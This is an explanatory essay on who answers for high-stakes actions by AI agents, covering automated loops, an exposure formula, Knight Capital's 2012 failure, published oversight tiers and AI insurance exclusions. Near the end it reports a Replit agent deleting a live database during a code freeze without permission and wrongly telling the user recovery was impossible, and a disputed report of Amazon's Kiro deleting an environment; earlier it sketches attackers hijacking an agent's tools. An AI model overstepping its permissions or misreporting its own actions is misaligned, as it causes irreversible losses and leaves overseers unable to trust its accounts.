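# Responsibility for high-stakes automated actions: what an organisation should not fully delegate, and who answers for the rest

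## What an organisation hands over when it automates an action

Organisations have long delegated work to employees, contractors and machines, and they now also delegate it to AI agents. An agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a code repository, a mailbox or a payment system. It can merge a change into a company's software, publish a notice, pay a supplier or decide an insurance claim, sometimes without anyone checking the individual step. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* reports that in a 2025 survey of 300 senior executives by the accounting firm PwC, 79% said their companies were adopting agents, though only 17% reported full adoption across almost all workflows. Giving work to an agent determines what will perform it but not who must answer when it goes wrong, even in a small transaction.

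In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a manufacturer uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads a forged email that appears to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details. It updates the supplier's record, matches an invoice for £38,000 to a purchase order and prepares the payment. A finance manager with thirty payments in her queue sees that the name, amount and account number match the firm's records, and approves it. The fraud is discovered three weeks later, when the real supplier calls to ask why it hasn't been paid.

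Calling this the agent's mistake, or the manager's, mixes up four things that the firm treated differently when it automated its payments. The *task* is the work of reading the email, matching the invoice and filling in the payment, and the firm gave all of it to the agent. *Authority* is permission to take an action, which its holder can delegate and take back. The firm delegated some of it to the agent, which could edit supplier records and prepare payments, but only the manager could release money.

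*Accountability* is the duty of an identified person or body to explain an action and bear its consequences, and the firm did not pass it to the agent. When the supplier rings, the finance director asks the manager to explain, and perhaps also whoever let the agent edit bank details. The agent's log may help them reconstruct what happened, but the agent cannot bear the consequences. *Liability*, the legal obligation to compensate someone or suffer a penalty for harm, did not pass to the agent either. Ordinarily, the firm still owes the supplier £38,000. It may have a claim against the fraudster, a bank or a software vendor, each of which is a person or a company.

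On paper, the firm had sound controls. The manager's click was an *approval gate*, a point at which a process halts until a person with authority accepts or refuses the next action. The firm also followed *separation of duties*, the rule that whoever prepares an action may not also approve it. But the manager compared the payment with a record that the agent had just changed, so her check could only confirm that two pieces of the agent's work agreed. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, may have contributed, but a diligent manager looking at the same screen would probably have approved the payment too.

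ITPro's article treats a small invoice discrepancy and a change of bank details as different decisions within one workflow, and suggests that the second might need verification outside the agent's control. The change of details is therefore a candidate for a *reserved action*, one the organisation does not let an automated process complete without a person's decision. In this case, a call to the supplier's old telephone number would probably have been enough verification.

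### How an automated loop works

The invoice agent stopped and waited for a person, but an agent in an *automated loop* does not have to. It acts, checks the result and acts again until it meets a stopping condition, with no person deciding each step.

The loop starts with a trigger, which can be a schedule or a hook, an instruction that runs when some event occurs, such as a file edit (Belcic and Stryker, 2026, *What is loop engineering?*, an explainer for IBM). The agent then acts towards its goal, for instance by writing code. Next, the system runs a test or a second agent reviews the work, and the result feeds into the next attempt. The cycle repeats until the stopping condition is met. Belcic and Stryker contrast a vague goal, such as a faster website, with one that a machine can evaluate, such as code that passes all its unit tests and meets the stated requirements.

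A stopping condition can catch only the errors it tests for. Suppose the manufacturer took its manager out of the process and set the loop to run until it had either paid each invoice to the account on record or put it aside as an exception. Because the forged account is the one on record, the loop would pay it, pass its own check and stop.

Software developers have gone furthest with such arrangements. In *Loop Engineering*, Addy Osmani (2026) describes one he uses. Every morning an automation reads the previous day's failed tests, the open issues and the recent changes, and writes its findings to a file. For each finding worth pursuing, one agent drafts a fix in a separate copy of the code and a second agent reviews it. The loop then opens a pull request (a proposal to merge the change) and updates the ticket. It sends whatever it cannot handle to an inbox for Osmani. The file also records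 what the loop has tried, so the next morning's run resumes where the last one ended.

Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, describes the same pattern, in which a machine takes work from a queue, attempts it and stops, and the surrounding software then determines whether the work is finished. With an ordinary coding assistant, a person makes that judgement after every attempt. In a loop, the organisation hands over that judgement as well as the work.

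Firms have run unattended software for decades, such as payroll programs that pay thousands of people a month without anybody approving each transfer. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) separates software that executes from software that acts. A payroll program executes steps that somebody specified, and when it goes wrong an engineer can trace the path from input through code to output. An agent acts on a goal, which it splits into sub-tasks, selecting tools and revising its plan as it goes. Its behaviour depends partly on the material it takes in along the way, which in the invoice case included a forged email. A person who switches on a payroll program has in effect approved a known procedure, while a person who switches on an agent has approved a range of actions, some of which nobody thought of beforehand.

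This matters more when the action repeats. In Osmani's words, a loop running unattended is "also a loop making mistakes unattended". An automated process's *exposure* is the largest loss it can cause before someone notices and stops it. The forged email costs the manufacturer £38,000 if there is one invoice, and much more if the supplier bills every week and is slow to ring.

The name "loop engineering" for the design of such systems spread within weeks in mid-2026. On 7 June Peter Steinberger, a developer known for the OpenClaw agent project, wrote on X that people should stop prompting coding agents and instead design loops to prompt them. Machine Learning Mastery's *an introduction to loop engineering* puts the post's reported audience at more than 6.5 million views within days. Osmani's essay appeared the same day or the day after (accounts differ) and listed the idea's parts. It also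 quoted Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who had stopped prompting the model himself and said, "My job is to write loops." Osmani called the idea early, professed scepticism and warned about the cost. By 24 June Tarre's *How loop engineering is changing coding* (2026) was explaining the term to readers of a New Zealand trade site. Late that month the machine-learning teacher Andrew Ng took it up in a newsletter, according to rickhigh's *Loop Engineering Stopped Being a Buzzword the Second People Started Teaching It*. Developers who a year or two earlier had typed each instruction and read each reply were now recommending to one another that people be left out of the individual step, though these accounts don't measure how many organisations run loops on anything important.

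### Why the duty to answer does not move

An organisation can give an AI agent a task and the authority to perform it, but it cannot transfer accountability or liability for the result to the agent. Answering for an action means being subject to consequences for it. Nobody can punish a present-day agent in a way that matters to it, and it owns nothing from which to pay damages and loses nothing when things go badly. Any consequences therefore fall on people and organisations, whether or not anyone has settled which ones.

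Scholars have not agreed on what "accountable" means. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, in which Kaba counted 113 distinct conceptions. Kun (2025) offers a workable definition in *Can AI be Accountable?*. An agent, human or otherwise, is accountable to a forum, such as a court, a board or a supplier, if the forum can request information about its actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. Kun thinks that too much of today's AI meets none of these conditions. An agent built on a language model arguably meets the first two, since it will produce an explanation on request, although Dykstra warns that such explanations may not match what caused the output.

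The case is strongest for the third. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls the problem "sanction incapacity" and divides it into two parts. An AI system has no legal personhood, so nobody can sue, fine or imprison it, and it cannot experience a consequence as a consequence. An engineering manager interviewed for the paper said, "we cannot put an algorithm to jail."

When an employee signs off on a change, her employer can question and discipline her, a court can hear her testimony, and she has professional duties of her own. Dykstra argues that human delegates carry this accountability by default, whereas an agent's "approval" makes no one responsible unless somebody designs the surrounding system to assign responsibility. The same applies to the second agent in Osmani's loop. Osmani and the IBM explainer both recommend a separate reviewer because it may well catch errors that the first agent missed,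 but a checker agent, as Belcic and Stryker remark, is still just an agent. Splitting the work between two agents resembles separation of duties but doesn't add a second person who is accountable.

One objection to this argument, on Andy Masley's blog, is that the purpose of holding anyone accountable is to change bad behaviour or stop the offender from continuing, and that people can do both to an AI system by retraining it or switching it off. This seems right as an account of correction, but it omits the duties at issue here. Someone has to answer to the supplier, who wants £38,000 and an explanation, and someone has to notice the fault and order the retraining.

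Other critics would change the law. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman master let a slave manage. Legislators could require agents to have registered capital or insurance against the damage they do. Agents could then pay for that damage, although somebody would presumably have to put up the money. The paper also identifies a serious obstacle, since an agent under sanction could copy itself and acquire new credentials. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and argues that the law will need the option of holding agents themselves accountable, alongside or instead of the people behind them. On this view, holding only the principals liable would be like suing Wal-Mart for an employee's murders and leaving the employee alone. The proposal requires a way to identify agents with stable, coherent goals and attribute actions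 to them.

These arguments about what the law could become show that part of the claim depends on present institutions and technology, but a firm deciding this year what its agents may do cannot rely on them. Philosophers also dispute whether such systems sometimes leave nobody who fairly deserves the blame. That dispute is about the people involved, and neither answer would make the agent able to pay.

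### The 1979 line and the older rule

Writers on the subject often quote a rule from a 1979 internal IBM training manual: "A computer can never be held accountable." It follows, according to the manual, that a computer must never make a management decision. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard, 2026), an opinion piece by an executive at a security vendor, opens with this rule.

The page's origin is poorly documented. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes the image of the page first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet from an account called bumblebike. The account's owner confirmed that the page came from internal training in 1979. Someone had found it among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched for the presentation several times without finding it. The page may well be genuine, since branch offices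 apparently often produced material that nobody archived. But the attribution rests on one photograph and one person's word, so it would be rash to cite the line as IBM policy.

Its reasoning also has a gap, because the second sentence follows from the first only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, and large organisations have never worked like that. Under *The Commanding Officer* (2002), a chapter of U.S. Navy regulations, a commander may delegate authority to subordinates for the execution of details, but doing so "shall in no way relieve" the commander of responsibility for the whole command. A pilot who comes aboard to guide the ship is ordinarily considered an adviser, and the pilot's presence does not relieve the commander either. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, said of responsibility in testimony to Congress in 1961, "You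 may delegate it, but it is still with you" (reproduced in Cantonwine, 2014, *Caught in the Leadership Paradox*).

Civilian management writers taught the same rule. Stickney and Johnston (1983), in *Delegation and a sharing of authority by the project manager*, insist that a manager's responsibility "cannot be delegated away". Following a 1977 textbook, they break delegation into three steps. The manager assigns duties, grants the authority to carry them out, and thereby obliges the other person to account for how they used it.

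An AI agent can receive duties and authority, but it cannot take on the obligation to answer for what it does. When a finance director delegates a payment to a manager, the manager answers to the director for it, and the director answers to the board. If the director delegates it to an agent instead, only the director answers for it. The old rule therefore permits delegation to a machine, but this is worse than delegation to a person, and whoever delegates needs enough knowledge and power to answer alone.

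An organisation can remain responsible for an automated action without having a person approve every step, just as the commander does not steer and nobody approves each line of the payroll. *Own the Outer Loop* (Osmani, 2026) argues that people can leave investigating, building and testing to agents, so long as a person weighs the evidence before the work enters a system that others depend on. Agents, Osmani writes, "cannot inherit the consequences". Collard wants a stricter rule for some actions, such as payments, which an agent may research and draft but should never execute without explicit human authorisation. That rule may be wise, but it does not follow simply from the fact that responsibility cannot be transferred to an agent. The case for it has to rest on what a wrong payment could cost and whether anyone could get the money back.

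An organisation that automates therefore has to decide which actions to reserve, largely by comparing each action's exposure with the organisation's *loss capacity*, the loss it can bear and still meet its obligations. Everything it lets run also needs an *accountable owner*, a named person who answers for the automated process and has the power to change or stop it. The manufacturer had not named one, so the supplier's call went to whoever answered the phone.

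## Deciding which actions to reserve: can the worst failure be absorbed?

An organisation can let an automated loop complete an action unattended if it could survive the worst run of failures. Otherwise, it should reserve the action for a person or first limit the possible damage to an amount it could survive. This test ignores how likely the failures are, so it is stricter than most risk assessments.

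### From permissions to a figure

The first step is to list every action the system can take, which is usually a longer list than anyone intended. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, describes a procurement agent whose owners gave it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains that access, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. In another scenario, an agent that installs software patches also deletes the firewall logs, because a user asked it to and its permissions allowed it. These actions would appear on a list based on the agents' permissions but not on one based on their job descriptions.

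The list should also include actions that cost nothing in themselves but make later losses possible. In the forged-invoice case, changing the bank details moved no money, but if the supplier had billed £38,000 a week, that change would have cost the firm £114,000 over the three weeks before the supplier rang.

For each action the organisation then estimates how much one error loses, how many actions the system takes in an hour, how many hours would pass before someone stopped it, and what share of the money would come back. Together these give the exposure:

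exposure = rate × detection time × loss per error × (1 − recoverable share)

The formula assumes that every action in the window is wrong. This is harsh, but a faulty loop tends to fail that way because it applies a wrong rule to every case the rule covers. A clerk who misreads one invoice, by contrast, will probably read the next one correctly. An organisation can divide the result by ten only if it knows beforehand that a fault could affect no more than a tenth of its cases.

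Detection time is usually the hardest number to estimate. It runs from the first wrong action until the system has stopped, so it includes the time people spend working out what is happening and how to switch the system off. A fault that would last one hour on a Tuesday morning might last sixty over a weekend, so the test has to use the weekend figure if the loop runs at weekends.

An organisation can often absorb a smaller loss than its balance sheet suggests. A profitable company with its wealth in buildings may have little cash to pay next week's wages. A regulated firm may have to stop trading while it still has money, because its regulator requires it to hold a minimum amount of capital.

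### Refunds and supplier payments

Take a retailer with a loss capacity of $3 million that runs two loops, one refunding customers and one paying suppliers.

| | Refunds | Supplier payments | Supplier payments with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 300 | 40 | 10 |
| Hours until someone stops the loop | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss per error | $80 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total paid out in that time | $288,000 | $6 million | $1.5 million |
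| Recoverable share | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Exposure | $115,200 | $4.2 million | $1.05 million |

A refund loop that went wrong overnight would cost the retailer $115,200, which it could easily afford. The fault would have to run for about 13 days to use up the $3 million, so the retailer can delegate refunds.

The payment loop takes far fewer actions, but they are so large that three hours of wrong payments would cost the retailer $4.2 million. The retailer would exceed its loss capacity shortly after the second hour, so releasing a supplier payment is currently a reserved action.

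Now suppose the payment system will release no more than ten payments an hour, however many the agent requests. The exposure falls to $1.05 million, and the retailer can let the loop run. The agent is no more accurate, and payments will queue at busy times, though most suppliers would never notice.

The cap has to be a hard limit that the agent cannot exceed or alter. A column on ITWeb, a South African technology news site, points out that telling an agent to respect a spending limit offers little protection if the payment system lets it spend more. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), likewise favours blocking an action through access controls over prompting the agent not to take it.

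Even with a hard cap on the hourly rate, the retailer also needs to limit the total number of payments and the size of each one. At ten payments an hour, the loss still reaches $3 million after about eight and a half hours, so a fault that begins at six in the evening could ruin the firm before anyone arrives in the morning. If the loop also stopped after 40 payments until a person restarted it, the loss would be held to $1.4 million however long the fault went unnoticed. The $50,000 also has to be a maximum, because if it is only the average invoice, a single forged invoice for $5 million could ruin the firm.

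Recovered money may arrive too late. Without the cap, $6 million leaves the account within three hours, and if the bank returns $1.8 million the following month, the firm cannot use it for this month's wages. A cautious firm would set the recoverable share at zero unless it expects the money before its next large bills fall due.

All the loops draw on the same $3 million. Three capped payment loops with an exposure of $1.05 million each pass the test individually, but their combined exposure of $3.15 million fails it. Adding the exposures is right if one cause, such as a faulty update to a shared model, could break all three loops at once.

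### Why the average loss misleads

Many managers would object that the uncapped payment loop will almost certainly never fail for three hours straight. If the chance is 0.1% in any month, the expected loss is 0.1% of $4.2 million, or $4,200 a month. If the loop saves $20,000 a month in staff time, it seems worth having, even with no cap and no reserved action.

But the chance of at least one such failure over 60 months is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 5.8%. If a thousand retailers each ran the loop for five years, roughly 58 would suffer a loss bigger than they could bear. The average is accurate across all thousand, and a group that owned them all could pay for the failures out of the savings. A single retailer can't, because it collects no further savings once it has failed. A firm that runs ten such processes, each able to ruin it and each failing independently, has about a 45% chance of being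 ruined over the same five years.

The 0.1% figure is also nearly impossible to know. A loop with a true failure rate of 8% a month would still have about a one in twenty chance of running for 36 months without a serious failure. Such a record therefore does little to rule out rates below 8%, and the retailer's argument depends on a rate eighty times smaller.

This is the argument for leaving likelihood out of the test, but a firm that applied it everywhere would do very little, because even running a warehouse carries a risk of fire. Where no limit is practical, a board may reasonably accept a small chance of ruin. IMDA allows for this by telling organisations to judge whether the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) is tolerable. Boards rarely need to make this judgement for payments, because capping them has so little downside.

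### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In 2012 its order-routing software lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

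The router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, had relied on a counter to stop the small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 it wrote new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied this code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

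When trading opened on 1 August, orders reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg, which no longer had a working stop condition. The server responded to 212 customer orders by sending out millions of small ones, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The trades left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions (shares it had sold without owning them).

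The loss averaged about $115 a trade, not far from the $80 refund in the example above. The failure was ruinous because the trades went through at a rate of more than 5 million an hour.

People saw the failure almost at once, and senior staff watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the morning's average pace, the unwanted trades would have passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when volumes were high. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

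The engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Ten months before its 2012 loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight could absorb the first loss, but the 2012 loss caused what the SEC calls "significant net capital problems" and pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The following July, its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO. Knight paid a $12 million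 penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

SMARS was conventional software, not AI, but its failure shows that watching a fast system is a poor substitute for a limit that stops it. Knight knew how to build such limits, since it already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

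### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

A serious objection to reserving actions for people is that they make mistakes too. If an agent errs less often than the clerks it replaces, keeping the clerks seems to mean accepting more errors.

The objection is right for refunds. Suppose clerks get 2% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 0.5% wrong. Over the 3,600 refunds of a twelve-hour shift, the clerks make 72 errors and the agent makes 18. After the same 60% recovery, the clerks' errors cost $2,304 and the agent's cost $576. The agent may occasionally fail completely and cost $115,200, but it still costs less on average if that happens less than once in about 67 shifts. Because the retailer can survive a complete failure, it can choose the option with the lower average cost.

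Error rates alone aren't enough to decide whether to delegate the uncapped payment loop. Clerks' mistakes are mostly independent, and ten clerks seldom spend three hours making the same one, although a forged bank record could fool them all. An agent can make fewer errors than the clerks on ordinary days, but only the agent could lose $4.2 million in a morning.

The objection does hold where a person could do just as much damage. If a treasurer can already, with one click, transfer more than the firm could bear to lose, then a machine that cuts the monthly chance of such a loss from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers the five-year chance from 5.8% to 3%. The firm should then prefer the machine, if it has good reason to believe these figures. A clean record isn't reason enough, as the earlier arithmetic shows, so the firm would need tests that try to provoke the failure. It would do better still to cap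 the amount the treasurer can transfer as well.

Organisations should also run the exposure test on their manual processes, which they rarely do. Knight's staff missed a server, ignored the emails and spread the fault to seven more machines. Putting a person in charge of an action does not by itself lower its exposure, and reviewers also make mistakes.

### Losses that no cap makes good

The formula works for money because an organisation can replace money. It fails when a single error causes the whole loss, because even a cap of one action an hour allows that error.

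Death is the clearest case of a failure that an organisation cannot absorb. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a hypothetical AI scribe that invents a critical detail in a consultation note. The doctor doesn't catch it, and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. In a variant, the note feeds directly into a prescription order without anyone checking it. The hospital might well be able to pay the damages, but it would not have absorbed the loss, because the patient bore it. Similarly, a person who wrongly loses a home or a benefit may be compensated later, but the money does not undo the months spent without that home or benefit. The law reserves some decisions of this kind for people, regardless of the result of an organisation's own test.

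An organisation cannot reverse the loss when an outsider reads a secret or the only copy of a record is deleted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a person give approval before an agent deletes critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it, which makes sense because those records would show what the agent had done.

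Sometimes an organisation can make a loss recoverable instead of reserving the action. If it keeps a tested backup where the agent cannot reach it, a deletion is only an inconvenience. A leaked secret cannot be restored in this way, so the organisation has to keep the agent away from the data. For judgements about people, it can limit the agent to preparing the decision. In a case study in IMDA's framework, Bank of Singapore's agents read a client's tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on the source of the client's wealth. The agents make no decision on credit, risk or whether to accept the client, and designated staff validate each memo.

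Reserving an action for a person makes sense only if there is time to wait for them. A car's emergency braking system acts without asking the driver because the car would crash before the driver could answer. Where delay can kill, an organisation has to ask whether it could absorb the worst result of waiting, as well as the worst result of acting.

### Published tier schemes

Several bodies have published schemes for deciding what agents may do. These schemes rely on judgements of impact and reversibility, whereas the exposure test uses a sum of money. The schemes differ considerably in how much they allow.

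The six agencies' guidance is the strictest. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency and one of the six, released it on 1 May. Under the guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They should also classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require a person's approval before any high-impact action.

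These instructions seem to conflict, since an agent confined to low-risk tasks should have no high-impact actions to approve. One way to reconcile them is to treat the approval as a safeguard in case an agent goes beyond those tasks. The guidance does ask for mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself. Read literally, the guidance would rule out the capped payment loop, because payments are sensitive however many there are. This caution may be right for critical infrastructure and defence, which the agencies had particularly in mind, but it seems too strict for a retailer with a sound cap.

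*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts actions into three tiers. An agent can take low-risk, reversible actions on its own. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. AWS wants customers to write the tiers as rules in a gateway that checks every action before the agent can take it. If no reviewer answers in time, the request should go to someone else or fall back to a safe default.

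Notifying an operator shortens the detection time in the exposure formula and changes nothing else. If an operator reads the notice and stops the uncapped payment loop within an hour, the exposure falls from $4.2 million to $1.4 million, which the retailer could bear, but it stays at $4.2 million if nobody reads the notice. Knight's 97 emails were notices of this sort, so an organisation should put an action in the middle tier only if it knows who will read the message and how soon.

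Singapore's framework, which the government launched in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), sets no fixed tiers. It lists factors that raise the impact of a failure, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse, and factors that raise its likelihood, such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. It suggests human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and treats payments as irreversible. Elsewhere it describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need approval, which is closer to the exposure test.

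The framework also reports that Dayos, an automation firm, scored each type of request to its IT help desk on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, went to an agent alone. For another 30%, the agent diagnosed the problem and an engineer approved the fix. The agent didn't touch the remaining 10%, which included security changes and releases of software into live use.

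Dayos treats the first group as fully reversible and has a reviewer audit a sample of it biweekly. If that means every two weeks, a fault that users did not notice could run for up to two weeks. A password reset is also not always fully reversible, because an impostor who obtained one may have read the mailbox before the firm resets the password again.

The drug company MSD sorts whole agents into five levels of agency, based on the scope of their actions and permissions, the data they can reach and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review. MSD won't enable the highest level until it has software that enforces its policies while the agents run. Sorting by agent is simpler to administer for a company of 75,000 employees, but an agent with more freedom doesn't always expose the company to greater loss. A tightly scripted agent that pays suppliers may expose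 it to far more than one that browses the public web freely but can only write summaries.

### Whether insurance adds to loss capacity

Whether an organisation can count insurance towards the losses it can absorb depends increasingly on the policy's wording, because some insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI. Nobody yet knows how many have done so.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard forms much of the US insurance industry uses, published three optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Insurers can add them to commercial general liability policies, which cover claims that other people bring against a business. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to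 injury and damage from products and completed work (Insurance Journal, 2026). A lawyer who acts in coverage disputes told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, and that she expected rapid adoption. An executive at Verisk, ISO's parent company, who helped write the exclusions did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times, names AIG and Chubb among the insurers that now have the option to use the exclusions. AIG said it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, so having the exclusions available is weak evidence that it plans to use them. Verisk is also considering optional exclusions for agentic AI.

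The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary duties. The wording quoted in National Law Review excludes any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". This breadth may work against the insurer, because the exclusion could cover predictive text and courts interpret ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

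For now, most cover for AI losses is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes them. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered silently, according to Hindustan Times. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that existing cyber or property policies may pay for some business interruptions involving AI. In the UK, Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) finds that cyber policies do not yet commonly exclude cover for victims of attacks by AI agents, though insurers show signs of imposing blanket exclusions in general liability policies. If a business's own agent attacks somebody else, however, its cyber policy won't automatically cover the claim.

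Some insurers are instead selling cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients of insurers that do so to look elsewhere.

Even a policy with no exclusion may pay very little, depending on how it counts losses. Stewarts points out that thousands of agent actions might count as one event or many. Suppose the retailer has a policy that covers wrong payments, with a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $2 million for each event. Its uncapped loop makes 120 wrong payments of $50,000 each. If they count as one event, the insurer pays $2 million and the retailer's loss drops from $4.2 million to $2.2 million, which is within its capacity. If they count as 120 events, each one falls below the deductible and the insurer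 pays nothing. Until the insurer confirms in writing how it would count such payments, the retailer should leave the policy out of its calculation.

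## Merging and deploying software changes

An organisation can delegate more of its software work than of its supplier payments, because most steps in changing a program are easy to undo. A few are irreversible, and an agent with a password it should not have can take one of them without tests or review.

### From draft to rollback

Suppose the retailer with the refund loop asks an agent to change how its software calculates refunds, and the agent makes a mistake that adds $6 to each refund.

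The agent drafts the change in a separate copy of the code. As long as the agent can't reach any live system while it works, a bad draft wastes only a few dollars of computing, and the retailer can throw it away. Tests then run the new code on cases with known answers. If a test covers the kind of order the agent got wrong, that test fails within minutes and the agent tries again. Otherwise, a person or a second agent reviews the change. If the reviewer misses the mistake too, the retailer has still lost only the cost of the computing.

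Merging adds a change to the firm's shared code. The firm keeps every earlier version, so a developer can reverse a merge with a second change, known as a revert. Reverting takes minutes in the first few days and longer once others have built on the faulty code.

A merge is much riskier if it also puts the code into live use, as many hosting services allow. Railway hosts other firms' software, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes an "auto-deploy" switch that controls whether new code on a chosen branch goes live without a further step. An organisation that lets an agent merge code should check this switch, because it may also have let the agent deploy.

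The retailer starts to lose money when it deploys the change. At 300 refunds an hour, the mistake costs $1,800 an hour, or $21,600 over a twelve-hour night. If the retailer first sends only 1% of refunds through the new code, it loses $216 over the same night. This caps the rate in the exposure formula, which limits the loss even if nobody has noticed the mistake.

Rolling back, or returning to the previous version, stops the overpayments but doesn't recover the money already paid. It can also cause harm, as when Knight Capital's engineers removed new code and triggered the old code underneath. A firm should therefore rehearse a rollback before relying on one.

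### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores code. It does not restore data, secrets or anything that outsiders have already copied.

A *database migration* changes how a live database stores its records. Suppose the agent also tidies the retailer's order table by adding each delivery charge to the price and deleting the separate column. If the retailer then rolls back, the old code looks for a column that no longer exists, and nobody can tell how much of a $46 total was for delivery. Restoring last night's backup would recover the column but lose today's orders. A safer migration adds the new column, keeps the old one for a few weeks so that both versions of the code work, and deletes it only when nobody needs it. An agent can add the new column within limits, but a person should decide separately whether to delete the old one.

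Deleting a whole database is worse, especially if the same command deletes the backups.

Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, are harder to classify. If an agent cancels a token that the refund service still needs, refunds stop until someone issues another, which is inconvenient but fixable. If the agent instead expands a token's permissions, an administrator can restrict them again in seconds but cannot undo what someone did with the token in the meantime. If a credential leaks, the retailer can cancel it.

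Publishing a new version of software to customers also cannot be undone. The firm can withdraw the version from its site, but the copies on customers' machines keep running, with any faults they contain, until each customer installs a replacement.

In the three best-known incidents with coding agents, the problems arose in live data or live systems. Judging by the parties' accounts, none of the losses began with a faulty change that had passed tests and review and been merged.

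### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from instructions in plain language. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for the software industry, was using it to build an application and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. On 18 July 2025 he posted that the agent had deleted "our entire database" during the freeze.

Lemkin had not permitted the agent to delete the data. According to SFist (2025), it had standing instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the company's product had allowed an agent working in development, where programmers try things out, to delete data from the production database, which serves the live application. He called this "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible.

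Lemkin recovered the data manually after the agent had told him that a rollback would not work (Fortune, 2025). Anyone who believed the agent might have given up on data that could still be recovered. The agent also produced text about its own conduct, including a statement that it had "panicked" and, according to Tom's Hardware, a score of 95 out of 100 for the scale of the catastrophe. Such text is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

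Replit offered Lemkin a refund. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without changing live code. In October, Replit (2025) added a seven-day retention period for deleted databases, during which its support staff could restore them on request.

### Amazon's Kiro tool, December 2025

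In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's sources said that Kiro had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. The employee said there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted in The Stack.

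Amazon publicly disputed nearly all of this. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on). The event affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it and called the claim of a second event "entirely false". It argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual action.

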